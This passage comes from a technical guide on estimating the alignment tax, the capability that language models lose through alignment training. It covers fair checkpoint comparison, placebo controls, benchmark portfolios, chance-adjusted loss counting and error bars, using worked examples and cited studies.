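| End | 95 | 58 | 90 | 63 |

When both methods give 90% safe responses, method A lowers the capability score by 1 point more than method B. The difference appears to be 5 points when their last checkpoints are compared, mostly because method A's last checkpoint gives a higher rate of safe responses.

Saved checkpoints make it possible to compare methods at the same level of alignment with little extra compute, since one training run provides models at several levels. If Huang and colleagues had saved an early DirectRefusal checkpoint that gave about as many harmful answers as SafeChain's final model, they could have compared the two methods at that level. Without such a checkpoint, the two methods' results don't overlap, and extending either curve to meet the other would be guesswork.

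Lin and colleagues drew curves of this kind to compare ways of reducing the tax. For early stopping, they used the models from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. For other methods, they varied the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They also tried model averaging, which takes a weighted average of the parameters before and after alignment, so changing the weight gives a curve from one finished run. Averaging kept more capability at the same reward than nearly all the other methods. One exception was mixing pretraining text into the alignment data, which did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the benchmark even when the experimenter matches alignment correctly.

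The curves also depend on which alignment measure is on the horizontal axis. When Lin and colleagues compared rejection sampling fine-tuning with DPO, rejection sampling did consistently better. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the horizontal axis is the score from a reward model that rejection sampling trains on directly and DPO doesn't. An alignment measure that none of the arms trained on is better. For their experiments with larger models, Lin and colleagues used a separate preference model and GPT-4 as judges.

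Even the scale of the axis can change the picture. DPO's loss treats

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

as the probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one. On this scale, Yuan's margins of 1.09, 3.12 and 6.73 become about 75%, 96% and 99.9%. The router task lost about 23 points of accuracy between 75% and 96%. The second half of the run, which more than doubled the margin, adds only about 4 percentage points of probability. Someone who plotted the margin itself would see steady progress to the end, and someone who plotted the probability would wonder why training continued.

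### Matching the controls

A placebo control can't be matched to the aligned arm on alignment, because it isn't supposed to become more aligned. The experimenter should instead save it at the same steps and calculate a tax at each one. These taxes can then go on a plot against the aligned model's alignment measure at that step. In this invented example, the branch checkpoint scores 60:

| Step | Safe responses (%) | Aligned model | Placebo control | Tax against branch checkpoint | Tax against placebo |
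|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 85 | 56 | 57 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 95 | 53 | 55 | 7 | 2 |
| 400 | 96 | 50 | 55 | 10 | 5 |

Between steps 200 and 400, the placebo's score stays the same, while the aligned model loses another 3 points and its share of safe responses rises by 1 percentage point. The model at step 200 is therefore almost as safe as the one at step 400, with an alignment tax of 2 points instead of 5. A developer who saw only the last row would miss this option.

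Comparing the step-200 aligned model with the step-400 placebo would be a mistake in general, although here the placebo scores the same at both steps. In a longer or harsher run, the extra steps could damage the placebo and make the tax look too small. Matching on steps works for a placebo because the two runs use the same batch size and similar amounts of text. If the control uses a different kind of training from the aligned model, such as continued pretraining instead of reinforcement learning, the experimenter should use the alignment ledger to match the checkpoints on compute.

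### One stopping rule for every arm

The simplest fair rule is to train every arm for a fixed number of steps. Yuan did this with all eight seeds, and would have stopped a run early only if training broke down numerically or the margin passed 20. Another option is to stop the aligned arm once it reaches a target, such as 95% safe responses on validation prompts, and to stop its placebo at the same step.

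A comparison can be biased when each arm has its own rule for selecting a model. Lin and colleagues trained their DPO model for up to three epochs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which came at the end of the first epoch, although its reward had been slightly higher half an epoch earlier. For PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, they ran three seeds and kept the best model. Some PPO runs collapsed, and the model began refusing prompts or writing incomplete sentences. In one attempt to get a higher reward, they restarted a collapsed run from a checkpoint three rounds earlier. These are sensible ways to build a strong model, but they may account for part of any difference in capability between the DPO and PPO models. An experimenter who wants to estimate a tax should decide beforehand how to handle collapsed runs, handle those of the controls in the same way, and report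 how many there were.

The rule must also ignore the benchmarks used to calculate the tax. Ouyang and colleagues followed this principle when they chose their final InstructGPT models by human ratings, but not when they chose how heavily to weight the pretraining text that they mixed into the reinforcement learning. They looked for a weight that reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and those two tests are also among their reported results. The tax on them is therefore probably lower than it would be on similar tests that played no part in the choice. (InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on both.)

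A developer may have good reason to stop training when capability starts to fall. The stopping rule is then part of the alignment method, and the developer should apply it using separate validation benchmarks that cover enough abilities. If Yuan had stopped only when extraction accuracy fell, the run would have continued to the end while the model's score on the router task fell 30 points.

### What happens when one side picks its best checkpoint

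Scores vary from checkpoint to checkpoint partly by chance, and the highest of several scores is likely to have been raised by chance. Suppose a model's true capability is the same at five checkpoints, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points (1.16 standard deviations) too high.

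If the true tax is 2 points, the result depends on who gets to choose:

| Aligned model's score | Control's score | Average measured tax |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed checkpoint | One fixed checkpoint | 2.0 |
| Best of five | One fixed checkpoint | −0.3 |
| One fixed checkpoint | Best of five | 4.3 |
| Best of five | Best of five | 2.0 |

The last row is right only because both arms have equally noisy scores. If fine-tuning makes the aligned model's scores less stable, picking the best checkpoint raises its score more than the control's. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, so the bias in a real run is usually smaller than in this example.

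Yuan's results for individual seeds show the bias in real data. The average tool-call tax across seeds was at least 3.5 points at every checkpoint, but taking each seed's best checkpoint lowers the average to 2.8. Picking the best seed has a larger effect. The router tax at step 180 was 30.2 points on average but 16.9 for the best seed.

Selecting a checkpoint is less harmful if it is chosen on a different test from the one that measures the tax. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on long maths solutions with ordinary SFT and with a variant that stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. For each method, they kept the checkpoint that did best on maths. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this was step 700 for ordinary SFT and step 1,300 for the variant.

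They also tested instruction following with IFEval, where the score fell from 73.94 to 54.42 after ordinary SFT but only to 73.03 after the variant. They didn't use IFEval to choose the checkpoints, so the selection favoured neither method on it. The variant also trained for almost twice as long, so a shorter run can't explain its smaller drop. The maths scores, which they did use to choose the checkpoints, are probably slightly too high for both methods.

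Comparing two single checkpoints still gives only weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that scores outside maths fluctuated widely during ordinary SFT, so the score at step 700 may partly reflect which step they happened to stop at. Averaging the scores from a few checkpoints around the chosen one would give a steadier estimate, if the experimenter does the same for every arm.

### More than one branch checkpoint

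All eight of Yuan's runs started from the same saved model, so the differences between them show how much the result varies with the random choices made during DPO, but not how much it would vary with a different starting model. The starting model can make a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on the same maths data with ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 1.51 points on GPQA and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.24.

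An experimenter who can afford several runs should therefore spread them over several branch checkpoints. These could be models that went through the same pretraining but had different seeds for SFT, or checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the true tax between branch checkpoints, and σ_s the standard deviation between seeds from the same branch checkpoint. With B branch checkpoints and S seeds for each, the variance of the average tax is

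σ_b² / B + σ_s² / (B × S)

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between branch checkpoints (σ_b) and 3 points between seeds (σ_s). Eight seeds from one branch checkpoint give a variance of 4 + 1.125, so the standard error is about 2.3 points, and adding seeds could never bring it below 2. Two seeds from each of four branch checkpoints also take eight aligned runs, but the variance is 1 + 1.125 and the standard error is about 1.5 points.

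Extra branch checkpoints take resources to make, and each needs its own controls. A single branch checkpoint is fine for a study of one particular product, but the conclusion then applies only to that model.

### Keeping capability out of the alignment measure

Comparing models at equal alignment only works if the alignment measure doesn't also reward capability. Suppose a reward model gives half its weight to safety and half to correct answers. Model A gives 90% safe responses and 50% correct answers, and model B gives 80% safe responses and 60% correct answers. Both have a reward of 70. Someone comparing them at equal reward would conclude that model B's alignment method loses 10 fewer points of capability. But model B is also less safe, and we can't tell from this comparison whether its method would still lose less capability at 90% safe responses.

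*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general capability. A better score on such a benchmark may only mean that the model has become more capable.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has been used to measure both alignment and general ability. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate answers to its questions as evidence of truthfulness, one of their goals for alignment. Zhu and colleagues included it among their tests of general ability. After ordinary SFT on maths, the score of their Llama model rose from 55.14 to 67.08, although the training data was not about honesty. Their Qwen model's score fell by about 3 points. If TruthfulQA had been the alignment measure, the maths training would have seemed to improve the Llama model's alignment.

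Yuan's margin also mixes the two. The pairs of tool calls reward the model for choosing the correct tool, which is also part of the tool-call task. The other pairs favour responses that contain figures and dates, so they reward factual content along with a detailed style. The margin can also grow without any improvement in the preferred responses. At least 96% of its growth came from making the rejected responses less probable. When the margin reached 7, the model gave each token in a rejected response about a millionth of its earlier probability on average, while the preferred responses were about as probable as before.

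The experimenter can check whether the alignment measure partly tests capability by running it on the capability-only control at every checkpoint. If the control's score rises as it gets better at its tasks, the measure is partly a capability test. The experimenter should then use a narrower measure on which a more capable model has no obvious advantage, such as the rate of harmful answers to clearly harmful requests.

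A loss of capability can affect even a narrow safety measure. A badly damaged model may give few harmful answers because it can no longer write coherent ones. Counting incoherent answers separately from refusals at each checkpoint shows whether the model has become safer or only less coherent.

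## Choosing the benchmarks

Alignment training rarely changes every skill by the same amount, so the measured tax depends on the benchmark portfolio, which is the set of capability tests the experimenter runs and the weight each one gets. An experimenter can make the tax look smaller or larger, deliberately or by accident, by picking tests on which the aligned model does well or badly.

### Taxes of 1, 5 and 9 points from the same two models

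Tice and colleagues published every score from their capability tests, so a reader can try different sets of benchmarks. The table compares their baseline with the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining and midtraining. PopQA asks short factual questions, and CUTE tests whether a model knows which characters make up a word.

| Benchmark | Skill | Baseline (%) | Aligned model (%) | Tax |
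|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual recall | 53 | 51 | 2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| CUTE | Spelling | 33 | 31 | 2 |
| ARC Easy | Reasoning (school science) | 85 | 74 | 11 |
| PIQA | Reasoning (everyday physics) | 66 | 55 | 11 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Average | | 49.3 | 44.7 | 4.6 |

The average tax across all seven benchmarks is about 4.6 points. It is 1.25 points on MMLU, IFEval, PopQA and CUTE, and 9 points on ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Readers would conclude that the method has almost no tax if they saw only the first four results, or a large one if they saw only the other three.

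A set of benchmarks that makes one aligned model look better can also make another look worse. For the version with synthetic documents added in continued pretraining, the first four tests give a tax of 2.25 points and the other three give 1.33, because its MMLU score fell by 6 points. The version with documents added in midtraining also lost 6 points on MMLU, so Tice and colleagues' statement that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent holds only for the model in the table.

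Tice and colleagues suggest that some of the losses come from how their pretraining dataset, DCLM, was built. Its makers tuned the mixture of text on benchmarks that include MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. When a mixture is chosen because it scores best on certain tests, almost any later change to it will lower those scores, whatever the new text is about. Separating the benchmarks used for tuning from the rest gives the following taxes.

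| Model | All seven tests | Four tests used to tune DCLM | Other three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents throughout | 4.6 | 7.25 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic documents in midtraining | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Synthetic documents in continued pretraining | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Documents about AI filtered out | 1.4 | 0.75 | 2.3 |

The first three rows fit the explanation. The last row doesn't obviously contradict it, because the filtered model trained on repeated DCLM documents in place of the removed ones, so none of its training text came from outside the tuned mixture. But the three untuned tests also left less room for a loss, since a model that scores 11% on PopQA can't lose more than 11 points. The documents may also have damaged reasoning directly. A placebo with the same amount of text from the same writing models, but on subjects unrelated to AI, could separate these causes.

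The published scores are whole percentages, so a tax on a single benchmark could be off by up to a point from rounding alone.

### Listing skills before tests

The experimenter should list the skills that matter before looking for tests of each one. Starting from popular benchmarks tends to give some skills several tests and others none, and it sets each skill's weight by accident. In the table above, factual recall and reasoning each have two of the seven tests, so averaging over tests counts them twice. Averaging within each skill first and then across the five skills gives a tax of 3.9 points instead of 4.6. Either average is valid, but the experimenter should choose the weighting deliberately.

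Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, provide a list to start from. They divide what a language model does into three groups:

- what it can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, or solving the same maths problem in another language
- what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and how long its answers are
- how reliably it carries out instructions, such as using tools, keeping to a format, or remembering a commitment from earlier in a conversation

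They split these groups into 14 skills and cover them with about 30 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 14,500 test questions in total. Of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that they tabulate, nine tested factual knowledge, but none tested tool use or whether a model keeps its commitments over several turns.

They then fine-tuned seven chat models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on a mixture of general data and legal or medical data. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on IFEval, but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. Testing it only on MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have shown a small gain.

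SFT changed the models most. DPO did less damage and recovered some of the losses when it followed SFT. On instruction following, for instance, the Llama models were 13.5% below their starting point after SFT and 1.7% below it after SFT followed by DPO. Larger models didn't consistently lose less, and replacing the legal data with general data didn't consistently help.

These percentages aren't alignment taxes, because Thede and colleagues compared each model only with its own starting point and trained no placebo. The percentages are relative to the starting score, so a 10% loss from a score of 50 is 5 points. The paper also counts changes in style as forgetting. For example, after SFT on legal data, answers from the Gemma models scored 39.3% lower on verbosity, a change some users would welcome.

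The skills in the first and third groups belong in the portfolio for estimating an alignment tax. Alignment training is meant to change many of the default behaviours in the second group, and one of them, refusing unsafe requests, is often the alignment measure itself, so the experimenter should report those behaviours separately. One exception is how much of the needed information an answer covers. This belongs in the portfolio because a model that leaves out needed information after alignment training has become less useful.

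### Fixing the tests and weights in advance

Choosing tests after seeing the scores biases the estimated tax, even if every score is reported accurately. Suppose alignment has no effect on any of seven tests, and each measured tax has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the experimenter reports only the three tests that most favour the aligned model, the average reported tax will be about −2.5 points, while reporting the three least favourable will give about +2.5.

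The experimenter should also choose the benchmark weights before testing. A developer of coding tools, for example, may reasonably give maths and tool use half of the total weight. If different users would want different weights, the experimenter can choose two or three weightings in advance and report the tax for each.

Prompts and sampling settings are also part of the portfolio. Tice and colleagues chose the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the number of solved examples in the prompt to get the best performance from their models as a group, then used the same settings for every model. Settings that suit most of the arms may not suit the baseline, even though this method doesn't favour any arm on purpose. Choosing the settings on a separate set of questions would be cleaner.

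### Including both likely gains and likely losses

A benchmark portfolio should include tests where the training ought to help and tests where it might hurt. *CapTrack* deliberately focuses on the second kind because it was designed to find what fine-tuning damages, and it reports gains on legal and medical tasks separately. A tax computed from its main portfolio alone would leave out the gains the training was meant to produce.

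Instruction following is an obvious place to look for gains from alignment training. Losses are likely in long chains of mathematical reasoning, which suffered most in the experiments with off-model data. Translation performance fell steadily as reward rose in Lin and colleagues' RLHF experiments. The benchmarks should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Dropping saturated and contaminated tests

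A saturated test is so easy for the models that they score near the maximum. In Yuan's recent tool-call test, the branch checkpoint got 158 of the 160 questions right, so the aligned models had almost no room to improve. Across eight seeds, Yuan counted 45 answers that changed from right to wrong and none that changed the other way. Any change on a saturated test therefore tends to look like a tax. Such a test can also miss a real loss, because a weakened model may still answer easy questions.

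Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the model. PIQA leaves plenty of room for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that scores 66%, but it would be a poor test for a much stronger one. Artificial Analysis has moved away from saturated knowledge benchmarks for the same reason. A test that is far too hard has the opposite problem. The model scores 11% on PopQA, so even a large loss of factual knowledge would lower its score by only a few points. Leaving PopQA out would raise the tax in the first table from 4.6 to 5.2.

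Before training the other models, the experimenter should use the branch checkpoint's scores to decide which tests to drop. A simple rule might be to keep every test on which the branch checkpoint scores between 20% and 90% after correcting for guessing.

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close variants of them, appear in the training data. Contamination can favour either model. If the control memorised test answers during pretraining and alignment training disrupts that memory, the measured tax will include lost memorisation as well as lost ability. If the alignment data resembles the test, the aligned model has had extra training on similar questions, which can raise its score.

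Yuan checked for the second problem. None of the 480 test questions appeared word for word in the training data, but the questions and the training data came from the same collection of company filings. At least 81 of the 160 extraction questions concerned a company and a section of a filing that also appeared in the preference data. Performance held up well on extraction but not on the router task, which shared no such material. Yuan acknowledges that familiarity with the companies may explain part of the difference.

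A search for identical text would miss overlap of this kind, so experimenters should also look for shared names, topics and sources. Rewording the test questions helps detect memorisation, since a model that has learned a skill should do about as well on the new wording. *CapTrack* includes reworded versions of MMLU and GSM8K to test robustness. Questions written after the models' training data was collected are even safer.

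The experimenter should publish the score on every benchmark, including any left out of the main average, and explain each omission. If Tice and colleagues had published only their averages, readers could not have seen that two of the seven benchmarks account for 22 of the 32 lost points.

### Counting lost and gained questions

An average can hide changes within a single test. If an aligned model loses 50 questions that the control gets right and gains 50 others, the two models have the same score but different abilities. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare models question by question. They compare each model before and after training, and the same method works for a control and an aligned model:

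- share lost = questions that the control got right and the aligned model got wrong, divided by all questions
- share gained = questions that the control got wrong and the aligned model got right, divided by all questions
- tax = share lost − share gained

Here is an invented result on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| | Aligned model right | Aligned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
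| Control right | 610 | 90 |
| Control wrong | 70 | 230 |

The control scores 70% and the aligned model 68%, so the tax is 2 points. The table shows that on 9% of the questions only the control is correct, and on 7% only the aligned model is.

Some of these changes are due to guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the k options. With four options, a guessing model gets three questions wrong for every one it gets right. The 300 wrong answers from the control therefore imply about 100 lucky ones, which leaves 600 questions that it really knew. In general, for a measured accuracy a,

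lucky share = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

chance-adjusted accuracy = (k × a − 1) / (k − 1)

The adjusted accuracies are 60% for the control and 57.3% for the aligned model, so the tax rises from 2 points to 2.7. The adjustment multiplies any difference by k / (k − 1), where k is the number of options, which is 4/3 with four options and 2 with two. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the baseline of Tice and colleagues falls from 66% to 32% and their aligned model falls from 55% to 10%, not far above guessing, so the tax rises from 11 points to 22. Adjusting only three of the seven tests (PIQA, MMLU and ARC Easy) raises the average tax from 4.6 to 6.8 points.

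Harmon and colleagues also estimate how many questions a model would lose through guessing alone. They multiply the control's lucky share by the aligned model's share of wrong answers:

share lost by chance = (1 − a_control) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_aligned)

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.32 = 3.2%, so the adjusted loss is 9 − 3.2 = 5.8%. The formula for chance gains gives the same 3.2%, and the adjusted gain is 3.8%. If either result is negative, they set it to zero. (Their own example of the calculation contains a slip. When accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and the raw loss is 10%, they give an adjusted loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

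The estimate of chance losses is probably too low for a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose someone tests the same model twice on 1,000 questions. It knows 600 of the answers and makes fresh guesses on the other 400, so it gets about 100 of those right each time. Of the 100 lucky answers in the first test, about 75 will be wrong in the second. The formula predicts only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, or 30 questions, and the other 45 would count as real losses although the model hasn't changed. The prediction is too low because the formula applies the model's overall 30% error rate to the lucky answers, but the model is guessing on those questions and gets about 75% of them wrong.

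Real models often repeat the same guess, which makes the problem smaller. It was small for the reasoning model INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues think had barely changed from its starting model. After adjustment, INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. Their measure was also highly correlated across tests with a stricter one that counts a change only when two runs with different seeds agree. This supports the rankings but doesn't show that the size of each loss is right.

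Instead of relying on the formula, an experimenter can test the control twice with different sampling seeds. The number of questions lost between the two tests is the loss to expect when the model hasn't changed.

### Lost and gained questions in nearly 30 model pairs

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 small tests taken from larger benchmarks. They tested each model with at least three seeds. These are some of their chance-adjusted totals:

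| Model | Training after the starting model | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Continued pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continued pretraining on maths | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning training from a pretrained model | 5.4 | 10.3 |
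| s1.1-32B | Light reasoning training from a chat model | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Large-scale maths training | 28.8 | 4.2 |

They call a loss of 10 to 20% moderate and anything smaller low. (In *CapTrack*, a moderate loss is a fall of 5 to 10% relative to the starting score.) By their definition, continued pretraining on code caused low forgetting in all four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 6.4% to 8.0%, while continued pretraining on maths caused moderate forgetting. The maths model lost 20% of the questions on subjects such as history, law and philosophy and gained only 1.6%. A baseline made by continued pretraining on specialised text would therefore be a weak control and would make the tax look too small.

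An average can hide large changes from instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had almost the same overall accuracy as before tuning, although more than a fifth of the questions changed between right and wrong. On multiple-choice maths, 19.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12 points. In a category called Culture, 3.9% went from wrong to right and 25.3% from right to wrong, a net loss of about 21 points. The estimated effect of tuning therefore depends on how many tests of each kind are included.

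The choice of categories and prompts makes both figures less general than they appear. The culture category consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. Harmon and colleagues also grouped their tests so that those in the same category showed similar patterns of loss and gain, which makes the differences between categories look sharper than if the categories had been set before the results were known. They told chat models to reason step by step but gave pretrained models solved examples, which on MMLU contained no reasoning. Part of the gain in maths may come from this difference in prompting.

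Models trained on a narrow range of data, such as only maths or only code, generally lost more than models trained on a mixture. Harmon and colleagues found no clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. The models differed in many other ways, so these comparisons are weak evidence about causes. Harmon and colleagues also compared each model only with its starting point, so none of these losses is an alignment tax.

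In their safety tax experiment, Huang and colleagues tested s1.1-32B on three benchmarks, two of which, AIME24 and MATH500, come from the area where reasoning training had just improved the model most. On written-answer maths tests, including these two, 32.2% of the model's answers went from wrong to right after that training, and 1.4% went from right to wrong. These benchmarks suit the researchers' question of how much reasoning ability safety training removes, but they don't show whether the aligned model also lost general knowledge or common sense.

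### When the scoring creates a tax

Even a well-chosen benchmark can show a false loss if the grading program accepts only one way of writing the answer. On Yuan's extraction task, the model's average exact-match score over eight seeds was 61.6% at the checkpoint where the preference margin reached 3. The average rose to 98.8% when Yuan ignored differences in how the section of the filing was written, such as "1" instead of "Item 1".

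The branch checkpoint scored 97.5% with the lenient scoring. Compared with that, the exact-match score would mean a tax of about 36 points, and the lenient score means a gain of 1.3. (A fair exact-match tax would need an exact-match score for the branch checkpoint as well, which might be lower than 97.5%.)

Yuan fixed the lenient rule before the main run, so it wasn't chosen to improve a bad result. The loss on the router task remained under this rule, which accepts different spellings of the right category but not invented or wrong categories.

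The change from "Item 1" to "1" may still matter to some users, because a program that searches for "Item 1" would fail on the new answers. But this is a loss in following a format rather than in finding information, so it belongs with the instruction-following skills in the portfolio. The experimenter should report scores for both skills so that readers can see which one changed.

Harmon and colleagues had the same problem with models trained on code. Some of these models stored the right answer in a variable and printed it, so a program that looked for a letter such as "B" marked them wrong. The prompt also affected the results. The specialised pretrained models seemed to have forgotten far more when tested with a chat prompt and no solved examples than when tested with examples.

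As a check on the scoring, another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, graded the answers. The overall pattern stayed the same, but the apparent losses of the worst outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, shrank. The grading model was also given the correct answers, which may have made it too likely to accept doubtful responses.

The list of lost questions makes such errors easy to find. Before reporting a tax, the experimenter should read a random sample of the aligned model's answers to these questions and check whether each one is really wrong. They should also check the control's answers to the same number of gained questions, because correcting only the aligned model's marks would make the tax too small.

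## Uncertainty and tests of "no loss"

Even with correct marking, the measured tax can differ from the true one by chance. Readers need an interval around the estimate to see how large that difference could be. Claiming that alignment caused no loss requires a further test, because an experiment too small to detect a loss can also produce a measured tax near zero.

### Three sources of chance

Some of the error comes from the test questions. A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that could test a skill, and another sample would give a different score. Some comes from randomness in the answers. A language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The rest comes from the training seed. Repeating the same alignment training with the examples in a different order produces a slightly different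 model.

Reducing these errors requires more questions, more answers per question and more training runs, respectively. Testing one aligned model on a million questions would measure its performance very precisely, but another training run might still have produced a better or worse model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the error from questions and answers:

variance of the average score = (V + W / K) / n

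Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers per question. V is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, and W is the average variance of a single answer. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Using four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

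Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In Miller's example this triples V, which sampling more answers per question can't reduce. For multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought, it is better to score the model by the probability it gives the correct option, which removes the answer noise.

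*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which covers hundreds of thousands of pairs of models, reports that answer noise is typically larger than question noise when both models answer the same questions. Collecting several answers to each question is therefore a good use of a testing budget.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. Question noise affects only the second. An estimate of alignment tax is a claim about lost ability, so its interval should include question noise.

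### The standard error of a difference

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. A 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose a control and an aligned model each answer n questions once, with accuracies a_control and a_aligned. The unpaired standard error of the tax is

√( [a_control × (1 − a_control) + a_aligned × (1 − a_aligned)] / n )

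Readers can calculate this from published scores. It treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, so it is usually too large when they answered the same ones. In that case the experimenter can take the paired difference d on each question (the control's score minus the aligned model's) and use

√( variance of d / n )

When answers are scored right or wrong, the variance of d is the share of questions lost plus the share gained, minus the square of the tax. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 questions, the aligned model lost 9% and gained 7%, for a tax of 2 points. The paired standard error is √((0.09 + 0.07 − 0.0004) / 1,000), or 1.26 points, and the unpaired one is 2.07 points. The 95% intervals are 2 ± 2.5 points paired and 2 ± 4.1 points unpaired.

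Pairing helps more when the two models do well and badly on the same questions. Miller mistakenly calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula in the same paper gives a reduction of a half, to 1/12. An aligned model and its control are trained from the same branch checkpoint, so their scores should be strongly correlated.

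Both formulas assume independent questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

(1 / n) × √( sum over groups of [sum within the group of (d − average d)]² )

The correction can be large. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 for a single model's score, compared with 0.44 without clustering. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the unclustered one. Several answers to one question, or several paraphrases of it, also form a cluster.

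Using a language model as the judge adds error that more questions won't reduce, since the same judge marks all of them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt affected results in tests of safety and ideology. Ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

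### Intervals for the SafeChain result

The table adds unpaired 95% intervals to the taxes that Huang and colleagues measured when they aligned s1.1-32B with SafeChain.

| Benchmark | Correct before | Correct after | Tax | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (30 questions) | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 10.0 ± 24 |
| GPQA (198) | 116 | 102 | 7.1 | 7.1 ± 9.8 |
| MATH500 (500) | 458 | 437 | 4.2 | 4.2 ± 3.8 |
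| Average of the three | | | 7.1 | 7.1 ± 8.7 |

Only the interval for MATH500 excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The interval for the average is wide mostly because of AIME24, which has 4% of the questions but contributes 84% of the variance. By contrast, DirectRefusal lowered the number of correct GPQA answers from 116 to 70, a tax of 23.2 ± 9.6 points. The choice of questions and random variation in the answers can't plausibly explain a loss that large.

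These intervals are too wide in one respect, because Huang and colleagues gave both models the same questions. If about 50 or fewer of the 198 GPQA answers changed between right and wrong after SafeChain training, a paired interval for the difference would exclude zero. Checking this requires question-by-question results, but the paper gives only totals.

The intervals are also too narrow because each aligned model came from a single training run. If the tax varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the GPQA interval would widen from ± 9.8 to ± 12.5.

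The normal approximation behind these formulas also works poorly on a test as small as AIME24. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it usually makes error bars much too small on small benchmarks. Suppose the SafeChain model lost three AIME24 problems and gained none. The paired formula gives a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the true tax were zero) of about 7%. An exact calculation gives 25%, because three changes have a 2 × (1/2)³ chance of all going the same way.

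### How many questions and training runs are enough

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects a true tax of a given size. For a paired comparison with one answer per question, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − t²) / t²

In this formula, t is the tax as a fraction, and f is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If f is 10%, detecting a 2-point tax takes about 2,000 questions (7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004).

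| True tax | 5% of questions flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

*CapTrack*, with roughly 14,500 questions, could detect a tax of about 0.7 points if 10% flipped and every question had equal weight. GPQA, with 198 questions, is much less sensitive. In Miller's 198-question example, the smallest tax detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten (12.9 and 6.8 after correcting the slip). A single pass through a test like this would detect a true tax of 7 points, the size of SafeChain's measured loss on GPQA, only about a third of the time.

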